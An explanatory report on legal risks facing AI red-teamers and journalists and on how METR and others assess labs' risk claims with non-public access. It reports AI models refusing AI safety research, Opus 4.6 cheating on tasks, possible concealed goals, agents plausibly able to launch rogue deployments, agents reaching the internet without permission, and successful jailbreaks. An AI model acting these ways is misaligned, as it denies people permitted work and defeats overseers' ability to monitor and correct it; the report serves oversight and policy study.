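Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading AI companies' terms prohibited much of what safety testers do, including jailbreaking (getting a model past its safeguards). They knew of researchers whose accounts had been suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney, but withheld most details to protect them. In one public case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator produced plagiarised images. The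 evidence comes mainly from people who went ahead with their research, so it cannot show how many others the terms deterred.

### Computer misuse after Van Buren

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. Prosecutors can enforce it, and companies can sue under it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant did not violate the Act when he looked up a licence plate for money, because he had a valid login to the police database, even though he broke the rules on its use. Under this "gates-up-or-down" test, as the Court called it, people exceed their access when they enter files or databases that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose.

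A researcher with an open account who asks a chatbot forbidden questions has therefore probably not broken the hacking law. Some doubt remains because the Court did not decide whether only technical barriers can limit access under the law or whether a contract can too.

The legal risk rises sharply once a lab has closed a researcher's account. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, which had kept accessing Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP address. A banned researcher who returns under another name is in a similar position.

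A company that sues under the Act usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Van Buren* suggests that these must come from technical harm, such as damaged files, so bad publicity is unlikely to count. The social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate under the Act and for breach of contract after the nonprofit collected posts and published critical reports. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2024 and concluded that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed.

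The Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not bring charges over good-faith security research. CyberScoop reports that the bug-reporting platform HackerOne has since tried to get companies to offer similar protection for AI research. The department's policy does not stop a company from suing, and it defines security research as work on security flaws, which may not include studies of biased or harmful answers. Longpre and colleagues point out that OpenAI described prompting as hacking when it tried to get the *New York Times*'s copyright suit dismissed.

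### The refused copyright exemption

Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. Researchers requested an exemption to study harmful outputs from AI systems, arguing that the law stopped them from bypassing safeguards such as account authentication. Opponents said the request was too broad and unclear about which technical measures the research would bypass.

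The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024. The Copyright Office found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201 (final rule, *Federal Register*, 2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) explains that the obstacles were mostly terms of service and safety guidelines. An exemption would not have prevented a lab from closing a researcher's account.

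The reasoning behind the refusal implies that ordinary prompting seldom violates section 1201, which limits the setback for researchers. But a court could disagree. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, also thought the law would not apply to most of the research, but that certain prompts might count as circumvention. It accepted academics' statements that the law discouraged their work, and it supported an exemption.

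An exemption for security research under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act remains in force, but it requires the researcher to use a lawfully acquired device or have the system owner's permission. Someone testing a model on a lab's servers would generally need the lab's permission. The Librarian of Congress agreed that AI research deserved attention from Congress. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

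### Safe harbours and their exclusions

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues asked labs to make two such promises. Under the legal safe harbour, a lab would not sue over good-faith research that followed its disclosure policy, and would waive any terms that forbade the research. Under the technical safe harbour, the lab would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an appeal and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. In return, researchers would avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

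One objection is that attackers would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on people's conduct, which they would have to justify afterwards, and that universities could vouch for researchers in advance. This reply is more convincing for lawsuits than for account bans. A lab can take months to decide whether to sue, but it may have to decide within minutes whether to cut off someone asking about pathogens. Vouching by universities would also do little for freelance journalists.

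*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) made the case for a safe harbour to policymakers, after more than 350 people had signed an open letter supporting one. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and many co-authors, 2025) also proposed a system for reporting flaws, modelled on software security. Testers would file standardised reports, and companies would run disclosure programmes that covered more than security bugs and included a safe harbour. Because one flaw can affect many companies' models, the proposal also called for shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone affected.

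Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. In January 2026, HackerOne launched the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard commitment that companies can adopt voluntarily. Companies that adopt it agree to waive terms that conflict with good-faith AI research and not to sue over such research, even if the researcher bypasses technical protections. The statement does not expressly commit them to keeping researchers' accounts open.

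Anthropic and OpenAI offer narrower protection:

- **Anthropic.** Under its bug bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to sue people who look for flaws in its infrastructure and code in good faith. Jailbreaks, harmful content and invented facts are out of scope, although the company invites people to report them by email. It also asks researchers not to disclose a flaw until it has confirmed it in writing. HackerOne's record of the programme leaves the entry for the new AI statement blank, which does not prove that Anthropic has rejected it.
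- **OpenAI.** After reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the scope remained ambiguous. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI launched in March 2026 pays for reports of problems such as hijacked agents and ways to evade account bans, but it excludes jailbreaks. The company runs separate private programmes for some of those. Testers accepted into its biology programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to OpenAI's application page.

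Under its policy, Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered the most important condition of a legal safe harbour to be that the company does not have this power, and HackerOne's guidance also advises against it. Both labs' bounty programmes mainly help the company fix problems, so they are a poor fit for someone who wants to publish how often a model's safeguards fail.

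### A failure rate from a closed account

Suppose a university group plans to send 5,000 requests for dangerous help to a lab's public model. The lab closes the group's account after 2,000 requests, 240 of which (12%) got past the safeguards. The group publishes that figure.

The lab could sue for breach of contract, but it would struggle to show damage beyond the cost of 2,000 answers and embarrassment. *Van Buren* makes a hacking claim over the group's original requests weak. The claim would be much stronger if the group opened an account under a false name to send the remaining 3,000. It would be safer to ask the lab to restore the account and, if it refused, to publish the partial result. A true figure would not support a defamation claim, provided the group described it accurately. The group should also hold back the prompts that worked best until the lab had time to respond.

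The account closure also affects how to interpret the 12% figure. If the group sent its mildest requests first, the figure may not apply to the harsher ones it never sent. A real attacker might have lost the account too, so the group should report how many requests it sent before the lab acted. Other researchers could then try to repeat the test, which the group can no longer do.

### Publishing what someone else took

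Journalists who receive leaked documents have stronger protection in the United States than the people who leak them. The leading case is *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). An unknown person illegally recorded a phone call between two teachers' union negotiators, and a radio host, Fred Vopper, played the tape on air. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected Vopper because he had played no part in the recording, had obtained the tape lawfully and had broadcast something of public concern.

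The protection does not cover a reporter who helps a source break into a lab's system, because that reporter has taken part in the illegal act. The justices also declined to decide whether it covers publishing trade secrets. Two of the six in the majority said in a separate opinion that they supported only a narrow ruling, partly because the call had contained a threat of violence.

Under federal law, a person can be liable for disclosing a trade secret they know came from someone with a duty to keep it. The information must also have economic value because it is secret. An AI lab's training method probably qualifies, but the fact that the lab skipped a promised test probably does not. Courts are also reluctant to stop publication in advance. In 1999, for example, a federal judge refused to order a website to take down Ford's confidential documents, even though the publisher had probably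 broken Michigan's trade secret law. But in 2003, California's Supreme Court held that a court could ban the posting of code for unlocking DVDs because the technical details were not a matter of public concern.

A lab could also sue for interference with contract, which generally means knowingly persuading someone to break an agreement, such as a non-disclosure agreement. In 1995, CBS held back an interview with a tobacco insider because it feared such a claim. The risk is greater for a reporter who presses an employee to hand over files than for one who receives them unsolicited.

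Reporters who go undercover can also be sued for deception and disloyalty. After ABC reporters took jobs at the supermarket chain Food Lion under false pretences, a jury awarded the company more than $5.5 million. In 1999 an appeals court reduced this to two dollars and held that Food Lion could not recover for the harm the broadcast did to its reputation without proving defamation. A reporter who joined a lab's contractor workforce would face similar claims, and would probably also be bound by a non-disclosure agreement.

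### Protecting sources and resisting lawsuits

A reporter who can lawfully publish a document may still have to say who supplied it. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that reporters have no constitutional right to refuse to testify before a grand jury, and Congress has not passed a general law to shield them. Nearly every state gives sources some protection, some more than others. California's constitution bars courts from holding reporters in contempt for refusing to name a source. In 2006 an appeals court there applied this protection to websites that had published details of an unreleased Apple product.

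California's protection is weaker when the reporter is being sued, because a court can then impose penalties other than contempt. Federal courts also apply their own, usually weaker, protection to federal claims, so a lab might avoid much of California's protection by suing under federal trade secret law.

Most states also have laws against SLAPPs, which are lawsuits meant to silence critics by making them pay to defend themselves. In California, a defendant sued over speech on a public issue can ask the court early on to dismiss the claim. The company suing must then show that it would probably win, and its demands for evidence generally stop until the court rules. If the claim is dismissed, the defendant recovers legal fees. These laws often don't help against federal claims.

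The European Union adopted a directive on lawsuits meant to silence public criticism in 2024 and gave member states until May 2026 to put it into national law. It requires member states to let courts dismiss plainly unfounded claims early and order the claimant to pay the costs. EU courts must also refuse to enforce judgments against EU residents from abusive lawsuits brought outside the EU. But the directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, so it would not have stopped the German regulator's criminal complaint over the Wirecard reporting. EU trade secret law separately protects disclosures made in exercising freedom of expression.

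### An internal memo arrives

Suppose a reporter in California receives a lab's internal memo without having asked for it. In the memo, staff warn that the lab released a model before finishing a test that the model's system card describes as complete. They also explain which kinds of behaviour the lab's monitor misses.

*Bartnicki* gives the reporter good grounds to report the unfinished test, because the subject is of public concern and the reporter played no part in obtaining the memo. The monitor's blind spots are more likely to be a trade secret, and publishing them could help someone evade the monitor, so the reporter could describe them in general terms. Quoting short passages would carry less copyright risk than posting the whole memo.

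The reporter still has to find out whether the memo is genuine, preferably from someone who did not supply it. Asking the source to search a restricted folder for the test results changes the reporter's legal position, because it encourages a further breach and perhaps unlawful access. Asking the lab for comment is lawful but may alert it to the leak. Even where state law stops a court from forcing the reporter to name the source, the lab can still check who opened the memo.

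### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A company can impose legal costs on critics without suing them. During a lawsuit with someone else, it can serve them with subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it during its litigation with Elon Musk, who was trying to block its conversion into a for-profit business, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

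One recipient was the Midas Project, whose only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*). Johnston said OpenAI wanted to know which former employees and congressional offices the group had spoken to. Another recipient was Nathan Calvin of Encode. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Calvin said the subpoena sought any messages about SB 53 that he had exchanged with state legislators, students or former OpenAI employees. Some subpoenas also asked for donor information and every message that mentioned Musk, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

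According to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether newly active critics had coordinated with Musk and who had funded them. Several groups denied receiving money from Musk and called the subpoenas intimidation.

OpenAI's explanation is most plausible for its demands to the one group that had filed a brief in the case, and for its questions about Musk's money. It is less convincing as a reason to demand Calvin's messages about a safety bill, since the dispute was over OpenAI's corporate structure. The demands for information about contacts with former employees also threatened the confidentiality that insiders rely on when they speak to watchdogs, and watchdogs may not qualify for the protection that states give journalists.

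Laws against SLAPPs generally offer little help with subpoenas like these, because the recipient is not a defendant. But under federal rules, the recipient can object in writing, and the other side must then ask a court to enforce the subpoena. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, Encode objected and did not hand over the documents, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied.

In late August 2025, a magistrate judge temporarily blocked OpenAI from seeking further discovery into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and any role Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The ruling did not settle the nonprofits' objections, but it weakened the case for demanding their messages about Meta. No court appears to have ordered the groups to comply. Musk lost at trial in 2026 after an advisory jury found that he had sued too late (The Deep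 Dive, *What Elon Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit Loss Really Means*), and he said he would appeal.

The groups still had to deal with the demands, and some reported that insurers had refused to cover them. The Midas Project kept criticizing OpenAI. Six months after Johnston received his subpoena, it accused the company of violating SB 53.

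## What assessors with access to non-public information have found

Labs can ban or sue people who test their models uninvited, but they show assessors internal reports, test data and unreleased models that other outsiders never see. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed five of Anthropic's written arguments that a risk from its models was low or very low. METR agreed with the rating each time, although it often found the argument weak.

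| Review | Anthropic's claim | Non-public material METR saw | Timing | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Full report, internal review, sample test data, written answers, staff interview | 20 August to 26 October | Agreed |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low | Report with five redacted passages restored, internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | 11 February to 4 March | Agreed, but uncertain whether the model could hide bad goals |
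| May 2026 | Risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research is very low | Survey questions, internal review, some data on the pace of research | 6 March to 27 April | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment risk is low | Internal version of the August risk report | Published nearly ten weeks after the report | Tentatively agreed |
| November 2026 | Risk from automated research is low | Private version of the August report and extensive other data | Published about twelve weeks after the report | Agreed, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

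### Could the model hide its goals?

Anthropic's pilot report gave three reasons to think that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. The model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and it probably had no dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the first reason and mostly agreed with the other two.

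METR mainly objected that a model might not need written reasoning to hide a bad motive. If training had made concealment a habit, the model could do it without leaving any sign in the text that Anthropic's staff and monitors read. METR called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning and thought it unlikely in Opus 4, based on experience with earlier models and on Opus 4's limited abilities.

Anthropic had also cited experiments in which auditors found flaws that researchers had planted in a model, including the one with four teams and a hidden objective. METR was not surprised that the auditors succeeded, because the planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger. The experiments gave little evidence about whether Anthropic would catch subtle or rare flaws.

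The same doubt was stronger five months later. Anthropic argued that its tests of Opus 4.6 had found no evidence of dangerous goals and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts the first claim but rates the second "uncertain".

In its own measurements of how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. This comparison is rough because the set-ups and the checks for cheating differed. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR also knew of mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had not caught, and inferred that the tests might have missed other behaviour, some of it possibly worse.

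The five redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. Anthropic's answers to METR's questions were more informative. For example, the company said that its experiments on covert side tasks had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at such tasks than the published score suggested. The public report did not include this information at the time. It made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected flaws.

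METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, which anyone could have observed without access to Anthropic's non-public information.

### The survey of sixteen employees

In the next review, METR was much more critical of the evidence. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development, in AI or in other fields, to a degree that might lead to catastrophe. Most of Anthropic's automated tests of this ability were saturated, meaning the models did too well for the scores to set a useful upper limit on their ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

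The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most sceptical answer employees could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 1%. Sixteen such answers would therefore fit either a very low risk or a substantial one.

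At first, three employees said such a replacement was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR pointed out that people may feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation, and that Anthropic had followed up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk. METR had no particular reason to think these five had felt strong pressure, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

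One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out. The key question appeared under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

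METR doubted that even a neutral survey would be reliable, because people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had cut their working time by about 20%, when it had actually added 19%.

METR also thought the argument missed part of the danger, because AI could greatly speed up research without replacing every researcher. If AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress might still become dangerously fast.

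METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the original report's evidence. It agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on the months Opus 4.6 had been public without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. METR recommended a larger and more neutrally worded survey that let employees give any percentage, or at least choose "below 1%".

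### Two verdicts on the August 2026 report

In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues did what METR called a "relatively lightweight" review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's next risk report, the one with eight numbered claims. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. METR described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

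Examples found only in the internal version of the report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Its agreement therefore gives little assurance that the models were aligned or that the monitoring worked.

METR had much more access for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review draws on a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other data that METR had received for a wider study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Both judgements can be right, because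 an early-warning threshold should be reached before the danger is.

Anthropic's private report revealed more than the public version, which put the speed-up that AI gave the company's research at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

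The public statement was true of the central estimate but gave a misleading impression of certainty. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's wider study estimated that capabilities were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. That is a somewhat different measure for a later date, but the width of the interval shows that the gap between 1.97 and 2 means little. Readers cannot repeat most of the analysis because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

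### When weak capabilities stop being reassuring

Several of these agreements depended on what the models could not yet do. That is a good reason to call a risk low, but it may not hold for long. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in a year.

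Assessors are also finding it harder to show that a model lacks an ability. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement also drew on earlier trends and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic.

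By September, METR was relying more heavily on information from Anthropic. It based its pre-release assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, the company's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, along with background information about earlier models. METR (2026) also had access to the model with its reasoning visible for ten business days, and used it to run a small number of its own tests. If outsiders' tasks become too easy to set an upper limit on a model's capabilities, the lab's own data may become the main evidence for its claim.

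### An assessment of four companies

In its broadest exercise, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, without starting from a lab's argument. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR prepared a private report for each company and then wrote the public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May.

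METR asked whether the companies' AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence as a detective might:

- **Means** covered what harmful actions the agents could take. The tests included eight open-ended challenges, from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026).
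- **Motive** covered whether agents might attempt such actions. METR placed known incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent had knowingly exceeded what its user wanted and one for how deceptive it had been.
- **Opportunity** covered whether an attempt could succeed against the companies' safeguards.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust, for instance against strong security measures. It expected the agents to become substantially better at this within months. The newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* points out that outside tests of the labs' internal monitoring also found weaknesses.

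The conclusion is cautious, since "plausibly" covers a wide range of probabilities. But METR reached it partly by testing models the public could not use, rather than only judging a company's account of them. METR also assessed four companies at once without waiting for any of them to release a model, so it could address risks from internal deployment that might never appear in a system card. Within days of publication, an internal OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, which is consistent with METR's assessment but does not prove it.

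In its public report, METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, and any company could have dropped out without explanation. Readers therefore learn more about the industry than about whether a particular company's claims were true.

### Government tests and a review of OpenAI's method

Government institutes also test some models before release. In 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and later OpenAI's o1. When the US institute tried publicly known jailbreaks on the Claude model, most got past its built-in safeguards. This finding came from the institute's own testing rather than a review of Anthropic's evidence. The institutes reported their test results but did not certify the models as safe.

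A government tester may also see behaviour that a lab rarely encounters. Earlier Claude models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research. Anthropic did not consider this a significant obstacle in its own work, but acknowledged that it was especially common in the UK institute's tests. When Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 refused much less often, METR at first objected that the reason needed more analysis, then dropped the objection after Anthropic explained it privately. The public can read Anthropic's claim and METR's acceptance of it, but not the explanation.

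The UK institute also tests models after release, and its July tests of Claude Mythos 5 led to two separate analyses of the model's unauthorised actions. Anthropic had promised to examine the transcripts, and did so in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own investigation at the same time. Anthropic would have risked being contradicted if it had misdescribed the transcripts, because the institute had them too.

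OpenAI has also had outside assessors review a method without repeating the experiment. While preparing gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained the model to estimate how dangerous a malicious person could make it in biology or cybersecurity. It then spent several weeks sharing test transcripts and details of the retraining with the assessors, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

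OpenAI changed the retraining process in response to the assessors' recommendations, and published which ones it had adopted and why it had declined the others. The assessors checked the method and the evidence OpenAI showed them but did not check the result itself, although OpenAI called the exercise a way to confirm its claims. OpenAI explained that few organisations outside the major labs have the equipment and expertise to run such experiments. After the release, however, any organisation or person with those resources could download the weights and try, which makes this claim much easier to check than one about a private model.

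### Agreeing with a conclusion and verifying an argument

An assessor who finds a lab's conclusion likely, for any reason, can agree with it without verifying the lab's argument. Verifying the argument would require confirming the facts in it and showing that the conclusion follows from them. The clearest example of agreement without verification is METR's May review, in which METR accepted Anthropic's rating but held that the company's evidence did not establish it.

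The difference matters most for the next model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a staff survey gives a reassuring result 95% of the time when a model cannot automate research and 60% of the time when it can. If other evidence puts the chance that a model can do so at 5%, a reassuring survey lowers it only to about 3%. An assessor would rightly agree that the risk is low, but almost entirely because of the other evidence. If the other evidence for a later model puts the chance at 40%, the same survey result lowers it only to about 30%. A lab that took the assessor's agreement about the first model as approval of its survey could underestimate the risk from the later one.

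An assessor's agreement with a lab may also add less independent support than it appears to. If both are reassured because a model has been public for weeks without a disaster, they are relying on the same fact. Cotra thinks talk of verifying and auditing is premature, partly because nobody can confidently limit the risk even over months.

Even so, the METR reviews did check some specific statements. The checks differ greatly in strength:

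| Statement | What METR did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot report marks all its redactions | Compared the public and full versions | Confirmed |
| Opus 4 is unreliable at long, complex tasks | Drew partly on its own earlier tests of Claude models | Agreed |
| No survey participant thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold | Compared the summary with details Anthropic supplied | Inaccurate, because one never directly answered |
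| Training put negligible pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning | Asked Anthropic for details | Anthropic found that the pressure may not have been negligible |
| Anthropic's answers about Opus 4's training and abilities are accurate | Interviewed one employee who had not seen the answers | Noticed no substantial inconsistency |
| Anthropic's estimates of the growth in effective computing power behind its models are accurate | Asked how Anthropic had made them | Could not verify them directly |
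| Anthropic had received no internal reports of relevant policy breaches | Asked Anthropic | Had only the company's answer |

The comparison of the two versions is the strongest check, because METR had both complete documents and could confirm that Anthropic had not removed anything else without disclosing it. The interview is much weaker evidence, because METR spoke to only one employee before it published, although it had asked to speak to several and Anthropic had issued an open call for volunteers.

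Anthropic corrected its claim about written reasoning after precise questions from METR. METR's assessment depended on several assumptions, which it had sent to Anthropic as a checklist. One was that training had not directly penalised the model for writing down suspicious thoughts, since this could teach it to leave them out and make its reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first replied that such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, changed its answer and revised parts of the report. METR did not inspect the training data itself, so it relied on Anthropic to investigate properly and report what it found. A request for evidence can also help before the assessor reads any of it. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth intrusion while assembling transcripts for METR.

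Anthropic also revised its reports in response to METR's reviews. An earlier draft of METR's October 2025 review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three and nine, largely because Anthropic had revised its report. After Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. These revisions probably improved the arguments, but a reader who sees only a lab's final report cannot tell how much of its rigour came from the assessor. METR published reviews of both versions of the Opus 4.6 report, so readers can see which problems it found before Anthropic made revisions.

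## Who decides what assessors see and publish

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001, Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and decided to do so. One of them noted afterwards that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year. Soon after, Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist who had objected to some of its accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron work.

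Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it was the largest client of Andersen's Houston office. The partners in that office audited Enron's accounts, and they depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole did.

As the SEC began to investigate Enron in October 2001, Andersen's Houston staff started shredding documents. They stopped in November, when a subpoena arrived. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later because of faulty jury instructions, but by then Andersen had given up auditing.

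Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act puts independent directors in charge of hiring and paying auditors, bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and requires a new lead partner on each company's audit after five years. It also created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms, and can fine them or ban them from auditing public companies.

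### What an audit has that an invited review lacks

A listed American company must have an auditor, but it can choose which one. The regulator's standards determine what the auditor has to examine. If managers withhold important records, the auditor must qualify its opinion or refuse to give one, and the SEC does not accept accounts without an opinion. A company that dismisses its auditor must announce the dismissal within four business days and disclose any serious recent disagreements. The auditor keeps its working papers for seven years, and inspectors can read them.

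Investors see a financial auditor's opinion, which is a few pages long, but never the working papers. They have some reason to trust the opinion because the company did not set the auditing standards and someone else inspects the auditor's work. AI assessors often publish much more of their evidence than financial auditors do, but no comparable rules apply to them.

The labs have described outside assessment as something they arrange when they find it useful. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the leading labs' industry body, lists three purposes: confirming a lab's own tests, testing its claims by different methods, and supplying expertise it lacks. Labs decide when to involve assessors and how deeply. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that labs usually granted access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose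 terms the public rarely saw, though several of those terms were public by the end of the year.

### From a veto to redactions at Anthropic

METR wrote its October review of Anthropic's misalignment claims under the older kind of terms, which gave Anthropic a veto. Anthropic did not use it, but an assessor that wants to publish may soften its criticisms in advance to avoid a veto. Readers cannot tell whether METR did so, though its criticisms were harsh.

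In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring a person embedded at one lab from working at a second at the same time.

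Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker publication rights. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged approving new evaluators' reports.

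METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is an example of redaction in practice. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, so the study began before Anthropic announced the new arrangement and overlapped with it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

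Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the key evidence. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether findings depended on them. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

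This right to disclose redactions keeps readers from mistaking a redacted argument for a complete one. But the public still has to rely on the assessor's judgement, which makes the assessor's independence more important.

Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but they may not be able to tell when a lab has left evidence out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that when METR examined Anthropic's February claims about automated research, it did not assess whether the company had been right to leave out non-public evidence.

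### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They differ considerably in what each assessor will do:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. It will examine training, tests and internal deployment, and whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.
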